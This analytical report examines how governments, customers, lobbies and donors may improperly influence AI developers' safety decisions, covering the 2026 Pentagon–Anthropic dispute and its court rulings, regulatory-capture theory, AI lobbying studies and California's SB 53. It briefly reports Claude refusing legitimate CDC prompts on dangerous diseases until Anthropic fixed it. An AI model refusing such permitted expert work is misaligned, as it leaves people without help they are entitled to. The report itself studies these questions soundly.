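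On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and prevent it from working with the Pentagon, any other agency or anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The first course would treat Claude as too dangerous for the military to use, even though the second would treat it as essential.

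Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments that relied on them up to six months, and warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude for payroll. The formal papers followed on March 3 and 4, under two different statutes. Also on March 4, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying the two sides were "very close".

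Almost all the force of the ultimatum came from what the government could do to Anthropic's business with others. The $200 million came to at most about $100 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of Anthropic's sales at their pace in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic could have lost that without much trouble. But more than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm, and it estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

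### The ruling for Anthropic

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under one of the statutes have to go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled for the company on August 27. She stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but in her view the government had wrongly gone far beyond that.

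Hegseth had relied on section 3252 of the military code, which allows him to exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. Lin held that this covers hidden attacks, and that a company openly insisting on contract terms isn't an adversary. The government first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but stopped defending that claim when the evidence showed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has it. The government also conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

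She also found that the measures violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking in public. In his memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the announcements came the day after Amodei's public refusal. Anthropic had also not received the notice and chance to respond that the Fifth Amendment requires. Lin drew particular attention to the government's argument, in a filing, that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. She took this to mean that the company could not have escaped the measures by signing.

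According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), Lin made her injunction permanent and refused the government even a short delay. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had violated the separation of powers.

### The ruling for the government

The appeals court in Washington had to consider a different statute, Section 4713, which is part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add a function to it, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its use. The court had refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reported that the court weighed a mainly financial harm to one company against having judges manage military supplies during an active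 conflict.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that this had already stopped government users from getting what they asked for. In his view, training a model to refuse manipulates how it works, and section 4713 does not require a bad motive. He therefore thought Anthropic's intentions made no difference, though he had no reason to doubt that it acted "with noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). He accepted that Lin could reasonably have reached the opposite result under section 3252, where the word "adversary" implies hostility.

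The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. On speech, it pointed out that Anthropic had argued for AI safety for years without reprisal, and that talks continued even after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. The government acted only when Anthropic refused the clause. Katsas describes the core of the dispute as "contractual" in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). On fairness, he held that the government could act first and hear Anthropic's objections afterwards. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he also accepted that Hegseth could break with Anthropic completely without reviewing each military system that used Claude.

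The two courts read the motive differently partly because they were judging different actions. Along with the designation, Lin had to consider the president's order and the ban on contractors' unrelated business, which are hard to explain as purchasing decisions. Katsas considered only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Michael's memorandum supports both readings to some extent, since it lists first Anthropic's contract terms and then its conduct in the press as reasons for distrust.

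Lin's account of the technical risk is more convincing. The best-documented refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude. Anthropic dealt with the problem once it heard about it. In the military version, the two disputed restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked the model to do. Katsas's worry about a future version trained to refuse has some basis, but the Pentagon tests each new model before deciding whether to deploy it.

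Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded from the surrounding words "sabotage" and "maliciously" that "otherwise manipulate" covers only subversive or deceptive acts. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her as saying that, under a broader reading, a contractor must "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She didn't need to decide the free-speech claim because she thought the statute didn't authorise the exclusion. The majority's reading might extend to a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay, according to National Law Review, because the company could also "deny" the government its use of a product.

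Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers practically every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the exclusion under section 4713 stands, so contractors must keep Claude out of their work for the Pentagon. Lin's injunction blocks the wider measures.

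### Should a supplier have a veto?

The government had a serious argument for its clause. Voters elect the president, who answers for the conduct of war, and nobody elected Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* describes the only outside brief filed on the government's side in Washington. The brief argued that a supplier able to withhold critical technology or put conditions on it creates a risk even if it means no harm. A commander planning an operation needs to know what the equipment will do.

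Two incidents gave the Pentagon some reason to worry. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions. If so, no sensible military would accept that arrangement for a missile attack. Then an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Anthropic did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. Still, an officer who had heard about the question might reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would object to the next operation.

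The government's appeal to what is "lawful" is also stronger than its critics sometimes admit, because Congress and the courts decide what surveillance is legal. A company that forbids some of that surveillance is substituting its own judgement for theirs. Anthropic may well be right that the law hasn't caught up with what AI makes possible, but that is an argument for Congress to change the law. A supplier with different politics could use the same reasoning to withhold its product from a policy that Anthropic's supporters like.

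These are good reasons for the Pentagon to insist on its clause and to buy elsewhere if a supplier won't accept it. They also support keeping Claude out of a contractor's weapons software, where the military could end up depending on Anthropic without having chosen to. They don't support much beyond that. A supplier that refuses a particular use and offers to help its customer switch hasn't vetoed anything if the customer can get a comparable product elsewhere, and Hegseth said he had many other suppliers. If Claude had been the only model that could do the work, "veto" would have been a much fairer word.

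### What a state can do that a private customer can't

A bank that disliked Anthropic's terms could have cancelled its contract and complained, but it couldn't have ordered other banks to stop using Claude, labelled Anthropic a danger to the nation, compelled it to hand over an unrestricted model, or hinted at prosecution. Lin described this as the difference between contractual and sovereign power. Courts give the government extra latitude when it acts like any other buyer, for example by ending a contract, but she held that the measures against Anthropic went well beyond acting as a buyer.

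The Supreme Court's decision in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerns the same kind of power. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, publicly urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the NRA, a gun-rights organisation. According to the NRA, she also told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. Because the case was at an early stage, the Court had to assume that the NRA's account was accurate. It held unanimously that, if so, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group as harshly as they like and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not use their power over third parties to punish its speech.

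Vullo, like Hegseth, could put pressure on her target through companies that needed her goodwill. Lin cited Vullo's case to reject the argument that the government had regulated only business relationships, not speech.

The First Amendment wouldn't stop a private customer from telling its suppliers to drop Anthropic, though other laws might. The Washington Examiner's *War Department's secondary boycott strategy against Anthropic could backfire* notes that antitrust law restricts joint boycotts by companies, and that labour law forbids unions from pressuring an employer through its trading partners. Both reflect the idea that making others refuse to deal with someone needs more justification than refusing to deal with them yourself.

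Under the baseline test, the Pentagon's ultimatum contained several separate proposals. Threatening to end the contract was as legitimate as any customer's threat to leave, because Anthropic had no right to the Pentagon's business. Threatening to stop Anthropic from trading with an aircraft manufacturer's payroll department was improper, whatever one thinks of autonomous weapons, because Anthropic had a right to that trade and Hegseth had no authority to take it away. Exclusion from other companies' defence work falls in between. If Katsas is right, Anthropic was never entitled to that work while it trained its models to refuse some requests, and Hegseth was only warning it of a lawful consequence. If Henderson is right, Hegseth was threatening to take away something Anthropic was owed.

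Zimmerman saw that a purely legal baseline gives weak protection when the party making the threat also helps decide what the other side is entitled to. Under the majority's reading, a secretary who wants a supplier to drop a restriction can treat the restriction itself as the security risk. A private customer can't enlarge its own rights this way, which is a good reason to expect a state customer to show that each measure protects the systems it buys. Only the exclusion from defence work arguably meets that standard.

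Anthropic kept both restrictions despite the ultimatum. The ultimatum achieved less than the ordinary bargaining before it, during which Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions on military use.

### Large private customers

Anthropic's revenue is fairly concentrated, with five customers providing 25% of it. For the first half of 2026 that would be about $4 billion, so each of the five would provide about $800 million on average, or 5% of revenue. That is half the share of the customer in the invented case, though the largest of the five may well provide more.

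A customer's share of revenue is only a rough guide to its power. If other buyers are waiting for computing capacity, Anthropic can sell them the departing customer's share and may lose little revenue. If demand is weak, Anthropic still has to pay cloud companies for the capacity it has promised to buy, and losing $800 million in half a year would hurt. The same customer could therefore be much harder to refuse in some years than in others.

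No public evidence shows that any of these five customers has changed, or tried to change, a safety decision at Anthropic. That is weak reassurance, because such conversations are private and a developer can loosen a safeguard for one customer without telling anyone else. Internal records would be better evidence. It would be worrying if they showed that Anthropic had relaxed a safeguard soon after a large customer complained, without running new tests, and had refused smaller customers who made the same complaint.

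The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, by comparison, was a customer that properly changed how a safeguard worked in practice. Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases can look alike whoever sends them. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to make the model usable for people with expertise in those diseases. The agency was a public body, but it apparently threatened nothing. Its influence was proper because it supplied a fact about who was asking, and Anthropic would have had the same reason to help if the agency had been its smallest account.

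A customer whose chief executive sits on the developer's board can have influence without issuing an ultimatum. Not For Private Gain pointed out that two of OpenAI's customers are in this position. The baseline test doesn't help here, because nobody is threatening or offering anything. The concern is a conflict of interest. A director whose company has built a product on OpenAI's models will usually want the next model soon, with few refusals, and may learn of a delay before competing customers do.

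Under OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety decisions, directors whose companies are customers may not favour those companies. But they may count a model's benefits to the public, and a director who has seen a model save their own staff thousands of hours might, in good faith, give that kind of benefit too much weight. These directors also know things that researchers may not, such as how often a safeguard blocks harmless work, and the board would lose that knowledge if it excluded them altogether. A better rule would let them give that evidence but require them to leave the room when the board decides on a release that their companies are waiting for.

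There is also no public evidence that either director has changed a safety decision. Since they joined in July 2026, OpenAI has paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which presumably disappointed customers. This is slight evidence against customers controlling the board, although OpenAI's managers may have made both decisions before the directors had any say. OpenAI could make this easier to judge by publishing how much each director's company spends with it and whether either director took part in the decision on Astra.

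## Can lobbying capture a company's safety decisions?

The trade group in the fourth invented case is neither a customer nor a shareholder of the developer. It wants a weaker release threshold, and the only way it can get one is by threatening an advertising campaign. People who dislike this kind of pressure often call it "capture", which usually means that an industry has gained undue influence over the government agency that regulates it. AI developers are more often suspected of capturing the state than of being captured, so the idea has to be adapted before it applies to them.

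### From Stigler to Carpenter and Moss

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He rejected the belief that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. In his view, firms gain more from rules that keep rivals out than from subsidies, which attract new rivals who share them. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in a new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

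Stigler's main example was the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, he found higher limits where farmers had more trucks, where the roads were better, and where railroads mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

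Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but readers have associated it with him ever since. Many also adopted his method of inferring a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this method makes capture far too easy to find, because every regulation benefits somebody.

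In a much-quoted letter from 1892, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to come to adopt the "business and railroad view of things". The letter shows only what one lawyer predicted, though scholars have cited it as evidence that the prediction came true.

Carpenter and Moss define capture as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Before using the word, they say, a critic ought to do three things:

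- set out a model of the public interest that other people could show to be mistaken
- show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the special interest
- show that the special interest meant to cause the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

Showing that an industry had a motive or benefited isn't enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss admit that this demanding standard may miss some real cases. Even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider the best American candidate for capture, they find the evidence of what the airlines did inconclusive.

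They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, a regulation does less good than it should but is still better than nothing. Under strong capture, the public would be better off without it, or with a completely new one. Moss and Carpenter suspect most regulation is weakly captured and strong capture is much rarer. Stigler worried about industries that wanted more regulation, but an industry can also weaken the rules or their enforcement, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They write mostly about industry but accept that unions could also capture a regulation, as could activists who value safety more than the public does.

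### Influence through information and shared outlook

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak asks why American bank regulators so often agreed with the banks before the 2008 crash. Some may have hoped for jobs in banking, but he thinks many sincerely believed that deregulation was good for the country. He suggests that people can adopt a view without being paid for it because they see those who hold it as members of their own group, look up to them, or know them socially. In 2010, when a team from the new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution, an executive there introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the team. "No, I'm one of you," replied the other person, who worked for a bank regulator. Kwak thinks the remark came partly from bank regulators' usual practice of keeping some staff on site at large institutions.

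Kwak calls this cultural capture, and it could easily happen at an AI developer. A safety team might trust a trade group's engineers because they used to work together, or admire a famous founder who thinks the tests are a waste of time. But the team may have even more in common with safety campaigners, since people who take jobs testing for catastrophic risks tend to worry about them already. Kwak notes that critics have accused environmental groups of capturing the Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff often cared about the environment before they joined.

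Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome, and adds that regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a shared outlook counts as capture only if the industry deliberately cultivated it for private gain and the public lost as a result, so two old colleagues agreeing about a test is not enough by itself.

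The law professor Wendy Wagner describes another route, information capture, in which an interest group sends an agency more technical material than its staff can check. American agencies have to consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, so a company with a large staff can take up much of an agency's time. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. They concluded that public comments alone were probably not a means of information capture.

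That is reassuring about one channel, but the study covered what people cited, not whether agencies changed anything, and its data wouldn't include private briefings. A developer's safety team could also be easier to overwhelm than an agency because it has a launch date to meet. Its one advantage is that no law obliges it to read everything a trade group sends.

### Interviews and news reports about AI lobbying

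For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, research and civil society, none of whom worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and selective disclosure of information in nine.

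Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy had been captured. They worried more about weak or absent regulation than about large companies using regulation to shut out small ones, which came up in only three interviews. They named 14 goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in most of the interviews. That makes Carpenter and Moss's first requirement hard to meet, because people who disagree about the public interest will disagree about whether policy has moved away from it.

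The study is a useful guide to what informed people had noticed by early 2024. It can't show how much any of these methods changed policy, because it relies on a small group of experts chosen partly for convenience, and the list may have prompted some of their answers. Later events support one of the experts' concerns, that companies' own safety policies, such as Anthropic's, were setting the agenda for regulation. In 2025 California passed a law built around such policies.

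In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used news reports instead. They listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, including lobbying, private meetings, bribery and hyping technologies, and looked for them in 100 articles. Seventy-five were Reuters articles from around the time of three global AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The other 25 came from a private forum where researchers had been sharing articles. The study found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none.

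Two people read each article separately. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, overlapped partly on 44 and chose none of the same ones for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any mechanism they couldn't agree on. This is a reasonable way to build a shared list, but the total of 249 depends heavily on judgement. It also depends on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles and 3% of the Reuters ones, probably because the researchers had shared articles about industry influence.

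By Carpenter and Moss's standard, few of the 249 instances would count as capture without further evidence. The most common mechanisms included disregarding existing laws and interpreting them in contentious ways. But a company that breaks copyright law hasn't thereby captured the copyright office. Birhane and colleagues say that their results don't show what effect the mechanisms had on regulation, though they also conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. The study provides a good list of things to look for and shows that news reports often mention them, but it doesn't measure how much AI regulation has been captured.

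### Lobbyists and election money

Lobbyists in Washington must report whom they represent and what they discuss. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), written for the campaign group Public Citizen, is based on a search of the House of Representatives' copies of these reports. In 2025, 3,570 lobbyists, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles, up from 1,332 in 2022. Because many lobbyists have several clients, Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 6,110 pairings. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55).

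These numbers are counts of lobbyists, not of dollars or hours, so someone who mentioned AI once in a year counts as much as someone who worked on nothing else. Many of the clients were hospitals, banks and manufacturers, which may have no opinion about how developers test their models. The data do show that a member of Congress who discusses AI with lobbyists will mostly hear from business, but they can't establish Tanglis and O'Grady's claim that the surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation.

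Election spending is harder to measure because donors usually care about several issues. Elon Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI, gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election, according to Birhane and colleagues, but he had many reasons besides AI. Other donations are more clearly about AI regulation. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its backers pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Developers therefore pay for campaigns on both sides, and a rule against "industry money" would restrict both.

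### A law that enforces the company's own promises

A lobby can affect a developer's safety decisions by changing the law the developer must obey or by pressing the developer to change its own safety framework. In California, changing the framework can also change a large developer's legal duties, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they write.

The law, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, lists what a framework must cover. A developer must describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft. It must review the framework every year. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. But the law doesn't specify how dangerous a model may be or how long testing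 should last, so the developer decides both.

A company therefore partly writes the rule that the state enforces against it. Legislators had some reason for this, since developers know their models better than officials do and a test written into a statute could soon be out of date. But it also lets lobbies change a developer's legal duty without speaking to a legislator. A trade group can do this by persuading the developer to raise its threshold, and a safety group by persuading it to promise two more weeks of testing. The developer must justify a material change in public, but it doesn't need the state's approval.

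The law also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one. A company's lawyers may therefore already favor the weaker framework that a lobby wants.

Traditional lobbying in the legislature was also active. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made risk assessments of internally used models confidential. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and Anthropic, unions and safety groups supported it.

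Showing that these amendments are corrosive capture would require evidence that developers or their lobbies obtained them and that they left the public worse off. The lower penalty seems the easiest to criticise, since $1 million is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. The good-faith exemption is easier to defend, because honest testers often disagree about what a result means and a developer shouldn't pay a fine every time a careful judgement turns out to be wrong.

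The same standard can be applied to a developer's framework if something can stand in for the public interest. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket using the purpose that the legislature wrote into a statute. For a framework, the nearest equivalent is the purpose that the developer has published for it. A critic would then have to show that the framework had moved away from that purpose and that an outside party had deliberately caused much of the move. If the developer weakened the framework only because its own executives wanted more sales, that would be a broken promise or a bad policy, but not capture by a lobby.

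### Campaigns for less caution and for more

The best-known industry campaign against a testing law targeted an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and take precautions. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that the relevant clause covered only people who lied to the government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying it focused on a model's size and cost rather than how people used it.

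Safety campaigners also have wealthy backers. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and was to help oversee the company's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy published these terms and disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, including Dario Amodei, also advised it. Many people who welcomed this grant would have been alarmed if a chip company had given the same sum and taken the same seat to speed up releases. Publishing the terms makes such an arrangement easier to defend, whether the funder wants more caution or faster releases.

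Open letters cost much less. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called on all developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading developer announced a pause in response. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" in a public statement and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

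Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model. The statement can't have caused the delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned the decision in its prospectus in October, but the timing could suggest that the campaigners had forced it. The example shows why Carpenter and Moss want evidence of cause as well as intent. The same evidence would be needed if an industry campaign had come shortly before a release.

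Developers also campaign for laws that would bind their rivals. In November 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". Sacks had made much the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025. Amodei replied then that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers, and that it had supported SB 53, which exempts smaller developers from its main duties.

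Amodei's reply is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush small start-ups, but a weaker answer to a worry about large rivals, since a compulsory wait could help whichever company is ahead to stay there. Sacks's charge is plausible as a warning, because Stigler would expect a leading firm to favour rules that hold others back. But it is too early to treat the charge as a finding. Congress hasn't adopted the plan, so policy has not changed, and Sacks would also have to show that the plan would harm the public. Wei and colleagues note that companies sometimes make accusations of capture that seem to serve their own interests, which is a reason to ask every accuser for the same evidence.

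### What American law protects

American law lets companies lobby for almost anything, including laws that would ruin a competitor. The main decision is *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). A group of eastern railroads had hired a publicity firm to turn people against the trucking industry, and the firm produced material that seemed to come from independent citizens and civic groups. The campaign helped persuade the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks, and the truckers sued the railroads under antitrust law.

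The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the railroads. It reasoned that officials need to know what people want, and that people don't lose the right to tell them by having selfish motives. The Court disapproved of the deception but held that antitrust law didn't forbid it. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), it applied the same reasoning to a union and large coal companies that had lobbied for a minimum wage that small mines could not afford. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine has an exception for shams, in which someone uses a government procedure itself to harm a competitor. For example, a company that files baseless objections only to delay a rival's permit gets no protection.

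The doctrine covers attempts to influence government, so it would protect a trade group that asks California to repeal SB 53. It probably wouldn't protect the same group for pressing a developer to rewrite its framework. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of a private association's electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and won by four votes. The Supreme Court held that they had no immunity from antitrust law, even though many states and cities routinely adopted the code as law.

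A safety framework under SB 53 resembles that code in that a private body writes it and a state enforces it. Even if a trade group lost the immunity, someone would still have to show that its members had unlawfully restrained competition, perhaps by agreeing to stop dealing with the developer until it gave in.

Advertising has its own protection under the First Amendment. In *Organization for a Better Austin v. Keefe* (1971), a Chicago neighbourhood group accused an estate agent of frightening white residents into selling their homes. It handed out leaflets in the suburb where he lived, hoping to make him sign an agreement to stop. A court ordered the group not to distribute them, but the Supreme Court overturned the order. It held that speech doesn't lose its protection just because the speaker means to coerce someone with it.

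### Deception, hidden money and threats

The law protects much lobbying that a decent person might still refuse to do, and deception is the clearest example. A false claim keeps the developer from judging the argument on its merits, whether the speaker wants more caution or less. Suppose a trade group tells a developer that the developer's safety threshold has blocked 40 harmless medical projects when it has blocked two. If the developer believes this and relaxes the threshold, it has made a decision that its own standards would not support. A safety group that inflates a test result to stop a release does the same kind of wrong. Honest mistakes are different, but a group should correct them. Early versions of the 2023 pause letter listed some people who had never signed it, and the organisers had to start checking names.

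Hidden funding is harder to judge. The railroads' publicity worked partly because readers thought it came from ordinary citizens. If they had known who was paying, they could have checked its claims more carefully. Yet some donors have good reasons to stay anonymous. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, because its members faced violence and the loss of their jobs. A reasonable rule would let a group withhold its donors' names from the public but not pretend to be independent. When the group asks a developer to change a safety decision, it should tell the developer if anyone with a financial stake in that decision is paying for the campaign.

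Almost every campaign contains a threat, so a threat alone doesn't make a campaign improper. An open letter, for example, implies that more bad publicity will follow. Under the baseline test for threats, a threat is improper if the group would take away something that the developer has a right to keep. True criticism wouldn't do that, but deliberate lies, stolen documents or harassment of the developer's staff would.

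### The trade group's threat

The trade group can properly threaten to run honest advertisements if it plans to run them. It can also say that the release threshold is too strict, that customers are suffering and that the developer should be ashamed. A rule against this would also stop the Center for AI Safety from publishing its statement.

The developer's response has to be judged separately. Suppose the advertisements would point out that the threshold relies on an outdated test, and the testers confirm this. The developer can then change the threshold, and everyone benefits. Now suppose the testers find nothing wrong with the threshold, but the chief executive weakens it anyway to avoid bad press. This seems to meet all of Carpenter and Moss's requirements. The framework has a published purpose, the new threshold serves it less well, and the group deliberately caused the change. One concession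 could amount to repeated influence, because the weaker threshold would apply to every later model.

In this case, a lobby would have captured a company's rule without breaking any law. Most of the blame would belong to the chief executive, who could have refused and put up with the advertisements. SB 53 might add a legal problem, because the developer would have to publish a justification. If it cited new scientific evidence that didn't exist, it could be making a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. It could honestly say that it wanted the advertisements to stop, but few companies would want to publish that.

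### The paid delay

In the fifth invented case, a donor offers the developer money to delay a release by six months. Unlike the trade group, the donor proposes an explicit exchange, very similar in form to the investor's $2 billion instalment for a release by a set date.

An important difference between the two payments is that releasing a model before the tests are complete might break a promise, while waiting does not. Safety frameworks normally specify when a developer must not release a model, and seldom when it must. But a delay can still hurt people. If the model would have helped doctors diagnose a disease earlier, waiting six months will harm some patients' health. The donor may be one of the activists Carpenter and Moss had in mind, who value safety more highly than the public does.

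A donor may also have a hidden motive. If the donor owned shares in a rival developer, the payment would resemble the "pay for delay" deals in which drug companies have paid makers of cheap generic versions to stay off the market. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court held that such deals can violate antitrust law. The developer should therefore find out who is paying and what they own before it accepts anything. It should also refuse any term that lets the donor influence what the testers report.

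If a model is too dangerous to release, the developer should hold it back without being paid. If it is safe enough, the developer may still accept a donor's money to delay it as an extra precaution, much as a landowner may accept money not to cut down a forest. But even when the payment is open and the donor has no other interests, a developer that has earned $50 million by delaying one frightening model has a reason to make the next one sound frightening too. An independent test before the offer would help, because the donor would then know how much danger the money was supposed to prevent.

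## Does outside money change judgements when nothing has been agreed?

When a developer wants an independent safety test of a model, someone has to pay the testers. Lessig's idea of dependence corruption, like other broad theories of improper influence, assumes that money can affect people's judgement even when they have promised nothing in return. If that assumption is wrong, a ban on bribes might be enough. Researchers have tested the assumption on pollution auditors, drug trials, doctors and credit-rating agencies, but only some of their methods can show that money changed the judgements.

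### Auditors chosen by the plants they inspect

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state had required its dirtier plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and reported their measurements to the regulator. An audit firm could not inspect the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plants still chose and paid their auditors. The average reported fee was 24,000 rupees (about $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors presumably weren't taking all the measurements.

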